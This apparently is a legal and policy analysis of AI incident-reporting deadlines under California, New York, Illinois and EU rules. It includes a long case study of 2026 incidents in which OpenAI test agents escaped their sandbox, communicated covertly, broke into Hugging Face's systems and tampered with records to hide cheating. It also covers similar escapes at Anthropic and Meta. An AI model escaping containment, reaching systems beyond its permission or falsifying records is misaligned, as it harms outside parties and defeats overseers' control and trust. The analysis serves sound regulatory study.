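| The company treats the finding as relevant only to customers | Day 180, from the release report |
| The company never assesses the risk from internal use and never releases the model | Possibly never |

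When internal use is shorter, the company may release the model before a quarterly summary has to report the risk. If the company releases a model after 60 days and assesses it on day 30, only 30 days remain for a summary to fall due. Filing dates are about 91 days apart, so one would fall within that period only about a third of the time. Otherwise, the state would first learn of the risk from the release report.

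### How much models improve during a three-month wait

In November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and counts the tasks that a model completes half the time. The growth during a wait is then:

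growth = 2^(months waited ÷ 3.6)

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks the best model can handle grows by a factor of 2^(3 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.8, during a three-month wait. If the best model could handle ten-hour tasks when the company finished an assessment, the best model three months later would handle tasks of about 18 hours. The factor would be about 2.6 over the 151 days in the example and about 3.1 over the full 180 days.

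METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, or growth of about 1.35 times in three months. That estimate was current when California enacted its quarterly schedule in September 2025. Under the newer, faster estimate, companies would have to file summaries about every 47 days to keep the growth between filings at 1.35 times.

The estimate describes successive models, not a single model that keeps improving, and it comes largely from software tasks. A model that handles tasks 1.8 times as long isn't necessarily 1.8 times as dangerous. But a regulator reading about a three-month-old assessment should expect the company to have a more capable model by then, possibly one it hasn't assessed yet.

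### Periodic reports compared with release-day reports

Making a report due at a particular event instead of on a calendar date might avoid these waits, but release is a poor choice of event. Companies often plan a launch date well ahead, so a report due on that date puts pressure on the people doing the assessment. If they find something worrying in the last week, they have to delay the launch or finish in a hurry. Arnold and Llerena cite METR among the organizations that argue for periodic reports because such reports avoid this pressure and save time.

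A periodic report can cover several models, including ones the company never releases. Staff can also describe an unfinished investigation in one report and give the result in the next. If the company reports only on release day, staff may have to reach a conclusion before the launch, and the authorities hear nothing during months of internal use.

The release report is still useful because it is public and covers a specific model just as customers get access to it. A company that files a summary on 1 April and releases a new model on 2 April shouldn't be able to wait until July to explain the new model's risks. The three states require both kinds of report, which makes more sense than requiring only one.

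A more serious objection is that the summaries discourage companies from assessing their models. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only an assessment creates a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous. Suppose two companies use equally dangerous models, but one makes four careful assessments in a quarter and must report them all to the state, while the other makes none and may have nothing to report. An official comparing their files might conclude that the first company was riskier.

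Companies have other reasons to assess their models, since they need to know whether a model might damage their own systems, and large developers must follow their published frameworks. But these frameworks can be vague, and a company that is worried about what it might find has an incentive to keep them vague. A minimum standard would work better, such as one assessment of every new frontier model before more than a small team can use it. If a summary was missing, the state would then know that the company had not met its duty.

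Illinois's annual outside audits may offer a partial check from 2028. In the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the audit covers compliance with the whole section on frameworks, including the duty to send summaries. An auditor with access to the company's records could compare the company's internal assessments with the summaries it sent to the state and find any assessments it left out. But an auditor could criticize a company for making no assessment only if the company's framework had promised one.

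## Applying the deadlines to the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the case shows how the notification laws treat a model in internal use.

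### What the companies knew, and when

The chronology below comes mostly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The entry for 16 July comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
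| 5 July | After a second alert, responders found that someone or something had taken control of an internal software service, and OpenAI took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it, and said it had told law enforcement |
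| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its models to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role publicly |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know the agents had built a message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

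Accounts differ on the date of the first warning. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, summarized a talk that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference on 5 August. In that summary, the activity came to light only through a system outage in early July. Three weeks later, the technical report said that staff had noticed something about 40 days before the outage. A regulator that relied on the first account would have counted the deadline from the wrong date.

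No outsider has checked the May date. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a 91-page review on the same day as OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had acted on what it knew.

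### Three categories that require harm

California's law was the only one of the three state laws that was in force. It applies to frontier models whether or not the developer has released them. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that played a smaller part in the breach. If both took more than 10^26 operations to train, the prototype's unreleased status did not exempt OpenAI from reporting.

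The categories for access to model weights and for loss of control don't apply, because they require a death or injury and nobody has reported one. The breach damaged only computers, although most people would call it a loss of control.

The catastrophic-risk category comes closer to applying because the statute's list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks like this one, but the damage was not on a catastrophic scale. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, which presumably cost far less than $1 billion. The state could argue that even a small harm from such a risk is enough, but it would still have to show that this intrusion carried a foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe.

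### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. Arnold and Llerena, legal analysts at the research group LawAI, wrote in July that it was "far from clear" whether it covered the breach. They thought each element was arguable, and they didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The August review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), partly answered that question. It reports that agents tried to disguise their cheating, including by tampering with records, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The statute refers to deceptive *techniques*, not motives, and falsifying a record in the developer's own system looks like one. But OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that fooling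 a scorer isn't deceiving a company.

The company's best argument is probably that the agents' deception was separate from their subversion of controls, since neither meets the definition alone. The agents subverted controls when they left the test environment, but mainly by exploiting software flaws, and much of their deception was about their test scores. The state could reply that activity records are a form of monitoring, so tampering with them is enough, even if the attempt fails.

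The law's exception for evaluations probably doesn't cover OpenAI's test. The exception applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability in a sealed environment. Arnold and Llerena also doubt that the exception applies, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The exception fits another case that KQED describes much better, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system.

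Arnold and Llerena consider the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in a model raise the possible consequences of its actions, they argue, and a breach with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI's response is some evidence that the risk increased. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and took it as a sign that hacking abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype. Taking precautions doesn't amount to admitting that the risk increased, but after reacting this strongly, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that it learned nothing about the risk.

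Based on the evidence now public, OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not reporting, though California could also have reasonably argued that it should have. California's argument was weaker on 10 August, when an official gave the state's view.

### "Did not meet the threshold"

At a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees that day, Bauer-Kahan asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether the state's new portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters' automatic transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He didn't say whether the portal had received any reports or go through the four categories.

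Snow was probably thinking of harm. He credited the point to Bauer-Kahan, who had said earlier that a loss of control must threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The reporting category actually requires one death or bodily injury. The background paper for the hearing, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), likewise describes reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out deception. Snow's conclusion was right if harm is the only test, but his answer doesn't address the deception category, which doesn't require harm.

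It also came 16 days before the two reports with the relevant evidence were published. OpenAI's witness said at the same hearing that he couldn't yet classify the breach legally because the company was still investigating.

The emergency office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, as the narrow definition shows, but few critics were asking for every incident to be reportable. An employee at an AI company falling for a phishing email is an ordinary cybersecurity incident. In this breach, the company's own models attacked another business without anyone directing them, which is much closer to what the legislature said it was worried about.

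The state might not have learned much from a formal report, because OpenAI's public statement already contained more than the state's form requires. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that the company's promised technical report would probably be more useful than anything SB 53 could produce. She may well have been right about OpenAI, but a mandatory report matters more when a company would prefer to say nothing.

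### Due dates if the breach was reportable

The table shows the deadlines that would follow from four possible starting points if the deception category applied. The New York and Illinois dates are hypothetical in any case, because those laws weren't yet in force.

| Clock starts | What OpenAI knew | New York and Illinois (72 hours) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face had suffered an attack by an unidentified AI | 19 July | 31 July |
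| 19 July | Its own agents were behaving unexpectedly | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | Its models were probably involved in the attack | 23 July | 4 August |
| 21 July | It was sure enough to say so publicly | 24 July | 5 August |

The first row is the weakest. On 16 July even Hugging Face didn't know which model had attacked it, and OpenAI inquired the next day as a worried customer. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI suspected its own models, so unless the state could show otherwise, it hadn't "discovered" anything.

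20 July is the best starting point for the breach as a whole. Counting from the first break-in on 11 July, the reporting lag for a company that used all its time would have been:

- California: 8 days to the alert + 1 day to make the connection + 15 days = 24 days
- New York or Illinois: 8 + 1 + 3 = 12 days

OpenAI published its statement on 21 July, before every date in the table except 19 July. Publishing a statement isn't the same as filing a report, but OpenAI could also have filed a report by then.

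The reportable event in this category is a model deceiving its developer, not a model attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI might have known about the attack on 20 July and learned about the altered records only later, while reviewing the agents' activity. It knew about the records by 26 August at the latest, when the outside review appeared. If the clock started that day, California's deadline would have been 10 September, more than five weeks after the deadline for the breach as a whole. The start date would be uncertain for the same reason under the reasonable-belief tests in New York and Illinois.

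### The warnings before the breach

The choice between 16 and 21 July moves each deadline by five days. It matters far more whether the earlier warnings were reportable, because reports on some of them would have been due before anyone broke into Hugging Face.

| Warning | Due after 72 hours (hypothetical) | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | 30 June | 12 July, during the breach |
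| 5 July | 8 July, three days before the breach | 20 July, a week after it ended |

These reports would have been about the earlier events, because the breach had not yet happened. It is doubtful that those events qualified. The exception for evaluations wouldn't have covered the May activity, which began in training runs, but OpenAI's account describes agents getting around restrictions more than deceiving anyone. By 5 July agents had taken over an internal service, which is more serious, but the same doubt applies.

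If the events did qualify, OpenAI could hardly argue that its leaders didn't know about them, since what its staff knew would generally count as the company's knowledge. It is less clear whether any one team knew enough, because one group saw the messages in May and another investigated the alerts in June and July.

California might have learned of the May activity from a quarterly summary ten days before the breach if OpenAI had assessed that activity as a possible catastrophic risk from internal use and had a filing due on 1 July. But the law didn't clearly require the company to make that assessment.

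### The EU's five-day period

As a signatory of the EU's Code, OpenAI had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware that its models were involved. It appears to have become aware on 20 July, which would make the report due on 25 July, or on 26 July if it became aware a day later. If the AI Office instead treated the breach as serious harm to property, OpenAI would have had 15 days, until 4 August.

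Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty, because the Act exempts testing before release and the duty covers only models already on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out the same gap, since the model mainly responsible was never released.

This argument works for the prototype but is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's report confirms that agents running on Sol also got into Hugging Face's production systems. If customers in the EU already had access to Sol, it was on the market, and the test didn't take place before release. The Commission treats versions built on the same large pre-training run as one model, which would weaken any argument that the tested version was different because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that the commercial version has. Under the same rule, the prototype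 might also count as the same model if it shares Sol's pre-training run, but OpenAI says only that the two are similar in scale.

OpenAI did file a report with the AI Office, probably about this breach, but the filing date is undisclosed, so outsiders can't compare it with 25 July. The Commission may also have heard informally before any formal report. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a reposted news story, an official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. If so, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, a day or so after making the connection. A phone call or an email isn't an initial report under the Code, but it would have given the AI Office the essential fact within the five days. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said, without giving dates, that the company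 had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check about 141,000 of its own test logs. On 30 July it announced three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. At the August hearing, Anthropic's witness said that an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and the organizations' names resembled those of the fictional targets.

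These cases fit California's definition less well than OpenAI's case does. Nobody was hurt, and the witness said the models believed they were still inside the exercise, which suggests a mistake rather than deception. The witness also said one of the models was not a frontier model. If it took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, California wouldn't have required a report on it even if someone had been injured.

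If the cases had been reportable and Anthropic had discovered them on the day it announced them, it would have had until 2 August to report them under a 72-hour deadline, or until 14 August under a 15-day deadline. It must have known somewhat earlier, so the deadlines would have been earlier too. Most of the delay was the time Anthropic took to detect the cases, because the evidence was in its logs but it had no reason to look until another company made an announcement.

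Meta disclosed a similar breakout around the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered California's law, and Snow told the hearing that the state knew of them through voluntary disclosure. The attorney general has since opened an investigation into the OpenAI breach, and OpenAI has asked the legislature to extend the law to models in training.

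The takeover of the German wiki took the longest to become public. OpenAI's agents used the site for two months in the spring and wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. According to The Next Web, Reuters found that the company's leaders had known weeks earlier. Those weeks would count against a deadline that starts at discovery only if the incident was reportable. But agents leaving messages on an abandoned website fit none of California's four categories unless they were also deceiving OpenAI.

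## Filing under several laws at once

From 1 January 2027, a company may have to report a single incident to authorities in three US states and the EU. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model that a company sells in both the US and the EU, then use the copy in an attack that seriously injures someone. At 09:00 California time on Monday 1 March 2027, the company discovers both the theft and the injury and immediately recognizes that both must be reported. It has signed the EU's Code, so it has five days to report a serious security breach.

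| Latest time | Filing | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | Emergency disclosure, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another appropriate authority |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | New York report | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Illinois report | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Saturday 6 March, or possibly Monday 8 March | Initial EU report | AI Office |
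| Tuesday 16 March | California report | Office of Emergency Services |

The emergency disclosure doesn't replace the other reports. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms this for New York. The 24 hours start when the company discovers the danger, so if it learns only on Wednesday afternoon that the thieves plan a second attack, it has until Thursday afternoon to tell the police.

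These dates are close together only because the company discovered the theft and the injury at the same time. New York and Illinois don't require a report of stolen weights until someone is hurt. If the company had discovered the theft on 4 January and the injury on 1 March, its EU report would have been due around 9 January, almost eight weeks before the state reports.

### Counting hours, days and weekends

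A period set in hours includes nights. The 72 hours end at 09:00 on Thursday in California (11:00 in Illinois and noon in New York). The reporting sections of the state laws don't exclude weekends, so a company that discovers the theft on a Friday morning should plan to report to New York and Illinois by Monday morning.

*Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (EUR-Lex, 1971) sets the EU's general rule for counting time. The day of the event doesn't count, but weekends and holidays do. If a period measured in days would end on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, it continues to the end of the next working day. The five days in the example therefore run from Tuesday to Saturday, and the rule would extend them to the end of Monday 8 March.

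A period of two days or more must also include at least two working days. This rule most affects the Code's two-day limit for reporting disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that learns of its model's involvement on a Friday would have until the end of Tuesday instead of Sunday.

It's uncertain whether a company can rely on the EU rule that extends a deadline to the next working day. The regulation containing that rule covers acts of the Council and the Commission, and the five-day limit comes from a voluntary code. A company could argue that the Code specifies how long it can take without breaching the AI Act's ban on undue delay, so the rule should apply. *Computation of Time Limits*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, gives this some support because it describes such extensions as a widely observed rule. But the initial report can be incomplete, so the company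 has little reason to test the argument and should file by Saturday.

California's reporting section has no rule for counting its 15 days. US states usually have general statutes for this, which exclude the first day and include the last, so the deadline in the example would be 16 March. These statutes also commonly extend a deadline that falls on a weekend, but this extension may not apply to a period set in hours.

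| Period | Discovery on Monday 1 March, 09:00 | Discovery on Friday 5 March, 09:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | Saturday 6 March, 09:00 |
| 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 09:00 | Monday 8 March, 09:00 |
| EU, 2 days | Wednesday 3 March | Sunday 7 March, or Tuesday 9 March under the 1971 rule |
| EU, 5 days | Saturday 6 March, or Monday 8 March under the 1971 rule | Wednesday 10 March |
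| California, 15 days | Tuesday 16 March | Saturday 20 March, or Monday 22 March with a weekend extension |

Time zones can also shift a deadline counted in days. The company made its discovery at 09:00 on Monday in California, when it was 18:00 on Monday in Brussels. If it had made the discovery at 16:00, it would already have been Tuesday in Brussels, and the company could argue for an extra day. The 1971 regulation doesn't specify whose calendar applies, so filing by the earlier date is safer.

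### One early report or several

The simplest plan is to send every regulator the same account by the earliest deadline. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends a single program for Illinois, California and New York, built around the strictest deadline. The law firm identifies that as Illinois's 24-hour rule, although California and New York have the same one.

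Under this plan, California's office would learn of the theft 12 days before its own deadline. For a company that all three laws cover, the New York and Illinois laws may in practice have shortened California's deadline to 72 hours. But the company could still lawfully report to New York on 4 March and wait until 16 March to report to California.

A company might prefer to wait because its report to California would be more accurate if, by 16 March, it knew how the thieves got in and whether they made other copies. Filing early with the EU also brings forward the next update, which is due within four weeks of the initial report if the incident is still unresolved. Filing on 4 March instead of 6 March would move that deadline from 3 April to 1 April.

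Filing separately makes inconsistent reports more likely. Suppose the company tells New York on 4 March that the theft happened on 20 February and injured one person. It then finds older logs and tells California on 16 March that the theft happened on 3 February and injured two. Both reports were honest, but New York still has the wrong date and injury count, and an official who compares the reports may suspect that the company hid something. Although amended reports are optional in the states, the company should send the correction to every recipient on the same day.

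Some differences between filings are legitimate. The EU asks for much more detail than the states do, and a company could truthfully tell the AI Office that it became aware of an incident on Monday and tell New York that it formed a reasonable belief on Wednesday. Explaining the difference in both reports would be wise. One internal chronology, with the evidence for each date, would make the filings easier to reconcile.

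### Sharing reports across borders

The company can't rely on one authority to inform the others. Officials in California and Illinois may pass incident reports to certain recipients, but these don't include foreign regulators. New York's law allows sharing with "other governmental entities", which could include the AI Office, though the law doesn't mention foreign authorities.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. They may exchange it with regulators outside the EU when necessary, but only under confidentiality arrangements that provide adequate protection. The exchange must also comply with international and trade agreements.

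No such arrangement with California, New York or Illinois appears to be public. It's also unclear whether a state emergency agency counts as a regulatory authority of a foreign country. The AI Office could therefore receive a detailed report on 6 March and be unable to send it to California, which might not get its own report until ten days later. The company is free to give each authority a copy of what it told the others, which is probably the fastest way to inform them all during an attack.

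Sharing a copy of a report doesn't count as filing it under another law. Illinois's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text, and the insurance publisher IRMI reproduces a similar clause from New York's law. The AI Act also doesn't accept a report to a US state in place of one to the AI Office.

A separate Illinois bill would have treated a developer as meeting one of the bill's safety requirements if the developer had a suitable safety protocol and agreed to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The act that Illinois passed has no equivalent provision.

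### Following a federal standard instead

All three states allow deemed compliance, which means they treat a developer that meets a designated federal standard as complying with state law. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, in the text from Counsel Stack. The document must also aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that wants to follow the designated document must declare its intent to the office.

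Once a developer declares that it will follow a designated federal standard, breaking that standard also breaks state law. Suppose New York designates a federal document with a 48-hour deadline, and a developer that has chosen to follow it reports after 60 hours. The developer has violated New York law even though the state's ordinary 72-hour deadline hasn't passed. This could make voluntary federal guidance binding on any developer that signs up to follow it.

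| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a qualifying federal standard | Optional, by regulation | Optional, by regulation | Mandatory, on the agency's website |
| Must the federal standard require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
| State duties it can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Copy of the federal report to the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |

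New York's copy rule matters most for the reporting lag. A developer in California or Illinois could report only to a federal agency, and the state would learn of the incident only if that agency passed the report on. New York would receive the report when the federal government does.

A federal standard that qualifies in one state may not qualify in another. For example, a seven-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days, but New York and Illinois could hardly treat it as equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. If the federal standard stops meeting a state's conditions, California and New York must withdraw their designations, and Illinois must update its guidance.

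As of early December 2026, no state appears to have designated a federal standard. There is little to designate, because federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents by a fixed deadline.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government might instead displace the state deadlines altogether. A valid federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption.

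President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Federal Communications Commission to consider overriding state laws with a national reporting standard for AI models. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive a legal challenge without clear authority from Congress. The order didn't suspend any state deadline.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included federal incident reporting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the override had begun in 2026, it could have kept the New York and Illinois deadlines from applying until 2029.

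A narrower bill followed on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, the bill would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would replace the state incident reports with a single report to the Commerce Department, due within 72 hours, with the clock starting at the same point as in Illinois. In the March example, the company would have to file that report by Thursday morning and would still have to report separately to the EU. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, but the bill doesn't give that option to the state emergency agencies or New York's new office.

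The bill would also require earlier warnings than the states do. Companies would have to report theft of weights and loss of control even without any injury. If the company had discovered the theft at 09:00 on 4 January, its report would have been due on 7 January instead of 4 March. The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach too, if a model escaping its test and attacking another company counts as loss of control. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Erin Houchin cited an escape that week as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

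The Commerce Department would have up to 180 days after enactment to set up its reporting channel. If the override of state law took effect immediately, companies might have no state duty to report and no working federal channel in the meantime.

The terms could still change. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Senators are negotiating a separate bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that they had published no text, so the bill's effect on reporting deadlines is unknown.

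### One national rule or several state rules

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue for uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". One federal report would spare companies from reconciling several accounts and would go directly to a government with intelligence agencies and national cybersecurity staff. Uniform standards would also give people in states without an AI law the same protection as everyone else.

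Only three states have these deadlines so far, all for the same kinds of incident. Most of the extra work in the March example is sending similar facts to several offices, which is a modest burden for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. A stronger reason for a national rule is to get information to officials who can use it.

State officials respond that Congress has failed to act. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Springfield Business Journal, "We are not willing to wait for Congress to act". Reporting to several agencies also offers some protection, since one may act on a warning that another overlooks.

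The July bill would give better early warning of stolen weights and loss of control than the state laws do, so replacing their incident rules with it would be a reasonable trade. Overriding the state laws without an equivalent federal duty would be much worse, because it would leave no general deadline for reporting to US authorities. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that even the July bill could have this result, because its ban on state rules could remain in force if a court struck down its transparency duties. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that makes the ban depend on those duties.

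## Penalties and enforcement for late or missing notices

A large developer that misses California's deadline for reporting an incident risks a fine of up to $1 million. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in annual turnover could in theory face a fine of €600 million for undue delay. Authorities can fine a company for a missing report only after they learn that it had something to report.

### The maximum penalties

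| Law | Failure | Maximum | Who seeks or imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Missing or late incident report | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, through a lawsuit |
| New York | Missing or late incident report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| New York | Missing disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, plus any program fees owed | Office within the Department of Financial Services, after a hearing |
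| Illinois | Violation of the act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| EU | Breach of a provider's duties under the AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. The same clause covers misleading statements, breaches of a developer's own safety framework, and missing documents such as the quarterly summaries. New York's penalty figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois's come from Latham & Watkins. Article 101 of the AI Act sets the EU maximum and applies only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

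The state penalties were once much higher. California's bill had a $10 million maximum before legislators cut it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would take in enough to cover a $1 million fine, 0.2% of that revenue, in about 17.5 hours, and a $3 million fine in a little over two days. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, and above that the maximum fine rises with turnover.

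### Smaller developers

The penalty clause in California's SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still file incident reports, make emergency disclosures and publish a basic report when they release a model, but the law sets no fine if they don't. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large, which would make it the only known company that could be fined.

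New York and Illinois modeled their laws closely on California's, so their penalties for incident reports probably have the same limit.

The Attorney General might still be able to use California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices" and allows penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Failing to file a required report is arguably an unlawful practice, though a smaller developer could argue that legislators deliberately spared it from penalties. If the state won, a court order to file the report would help the emergency office more than the $2,500 penalty.

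### One violation or several

California's clause doesn't specify whether a report filed 30 days late is one violation or 30. A single violation is the better reading, because the clause penalizes a developer that "fails to report an incident", which ties the violation to the incident rather than to the day. New York's legislators set a daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement but not for a missing incident report, which suggests that a late incident report is also a single violation there.

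Once a company has missed the deadline, another month of delay may not increase the maximum fine. The Attorney General could argue that a longer delay is more severe and warrants a larger fine, but only up to the $1 million limit. Article 101 of the EU AI Act expressly requires the Commission to consider how long an infringement lasted.

One incident can still lead to several violations. Suppose a large developer hides an incident that endangers lives. It misses the 24-hour disclosure and the 15-day report, ignores the response procedure in its published framework, and misleads the state in its next quarterly summary. California could claim four violations and up to $4 million. New York could claim $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in total, if failures arising from the same incident count as "subsequent" violations, which is doubtful.

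### Why detection matters more than the maximum

A company deciding whether to stay silent has more to fear than the fine. If someone exposes it, it may also face lawsuits, lost customers and closer supervision that it would have avoided by reporting on time. The expected cost of silence is therefore:

expected cost = chance of detection × (fine + other costs of being caught)

The table assumes that those other costs come to $50 million.

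| Case | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | $1 million | $2.55 million |
| Fine ten times higher | 5% | $10 million | $3 million |
| Detection four times as likely | 20% | $1 million | $10.2 million |

If staying quiet protected a product launch worth $5 million, a company that cared only about money would stay quiet in the first two cases and report in the third. Better detection has more effect than a higher fine because it makes the company more likely to bear all the costs, while a higher fine raises only one of them. Detection also gives the authority the facts about the incident, which is the purpose of the deadline.

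The maximum fine matters more in the EU, where a fine of hundreds of millions of euros could exceed all the other costs. But Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, so a company that files a report a few days late for the first time is unlikely to pay close to the maximum.

### How an authority could find a missing report

Incident reports have no expected date, so officials usually cannot notice that one is missing until someone tells them about the incident.

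Regulators are most likely to learn about incidents that stay inside a company from its employees. California protects any employee who tells a government agency that the company has failed to report an incident, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, so that no one mistakenly tells the Attorney General that they haven't.

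SB 53's whistleblower protection doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators, although companies often hire them to test dangerous models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed. The state's maximum fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is $10,000, one-hundredth of the maximum for a missing report. Covered employees can also sue for an injunction and attorney's fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. Companies may fear these lawsuits more than the fine.

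New York's act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but LawAI describes the state's general whistleblower law as broader than California's, so contractors in New York may be better protected.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. California's rules cover reports to public authorities and to certain people within the company, but probably not to a private research group. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, but the Associated Press reported in October that the three dispute its account. Nothing public suggests that the dispute concerned a missing notice, but employees who want legal protection would be wise to go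 to the Attorney General first.

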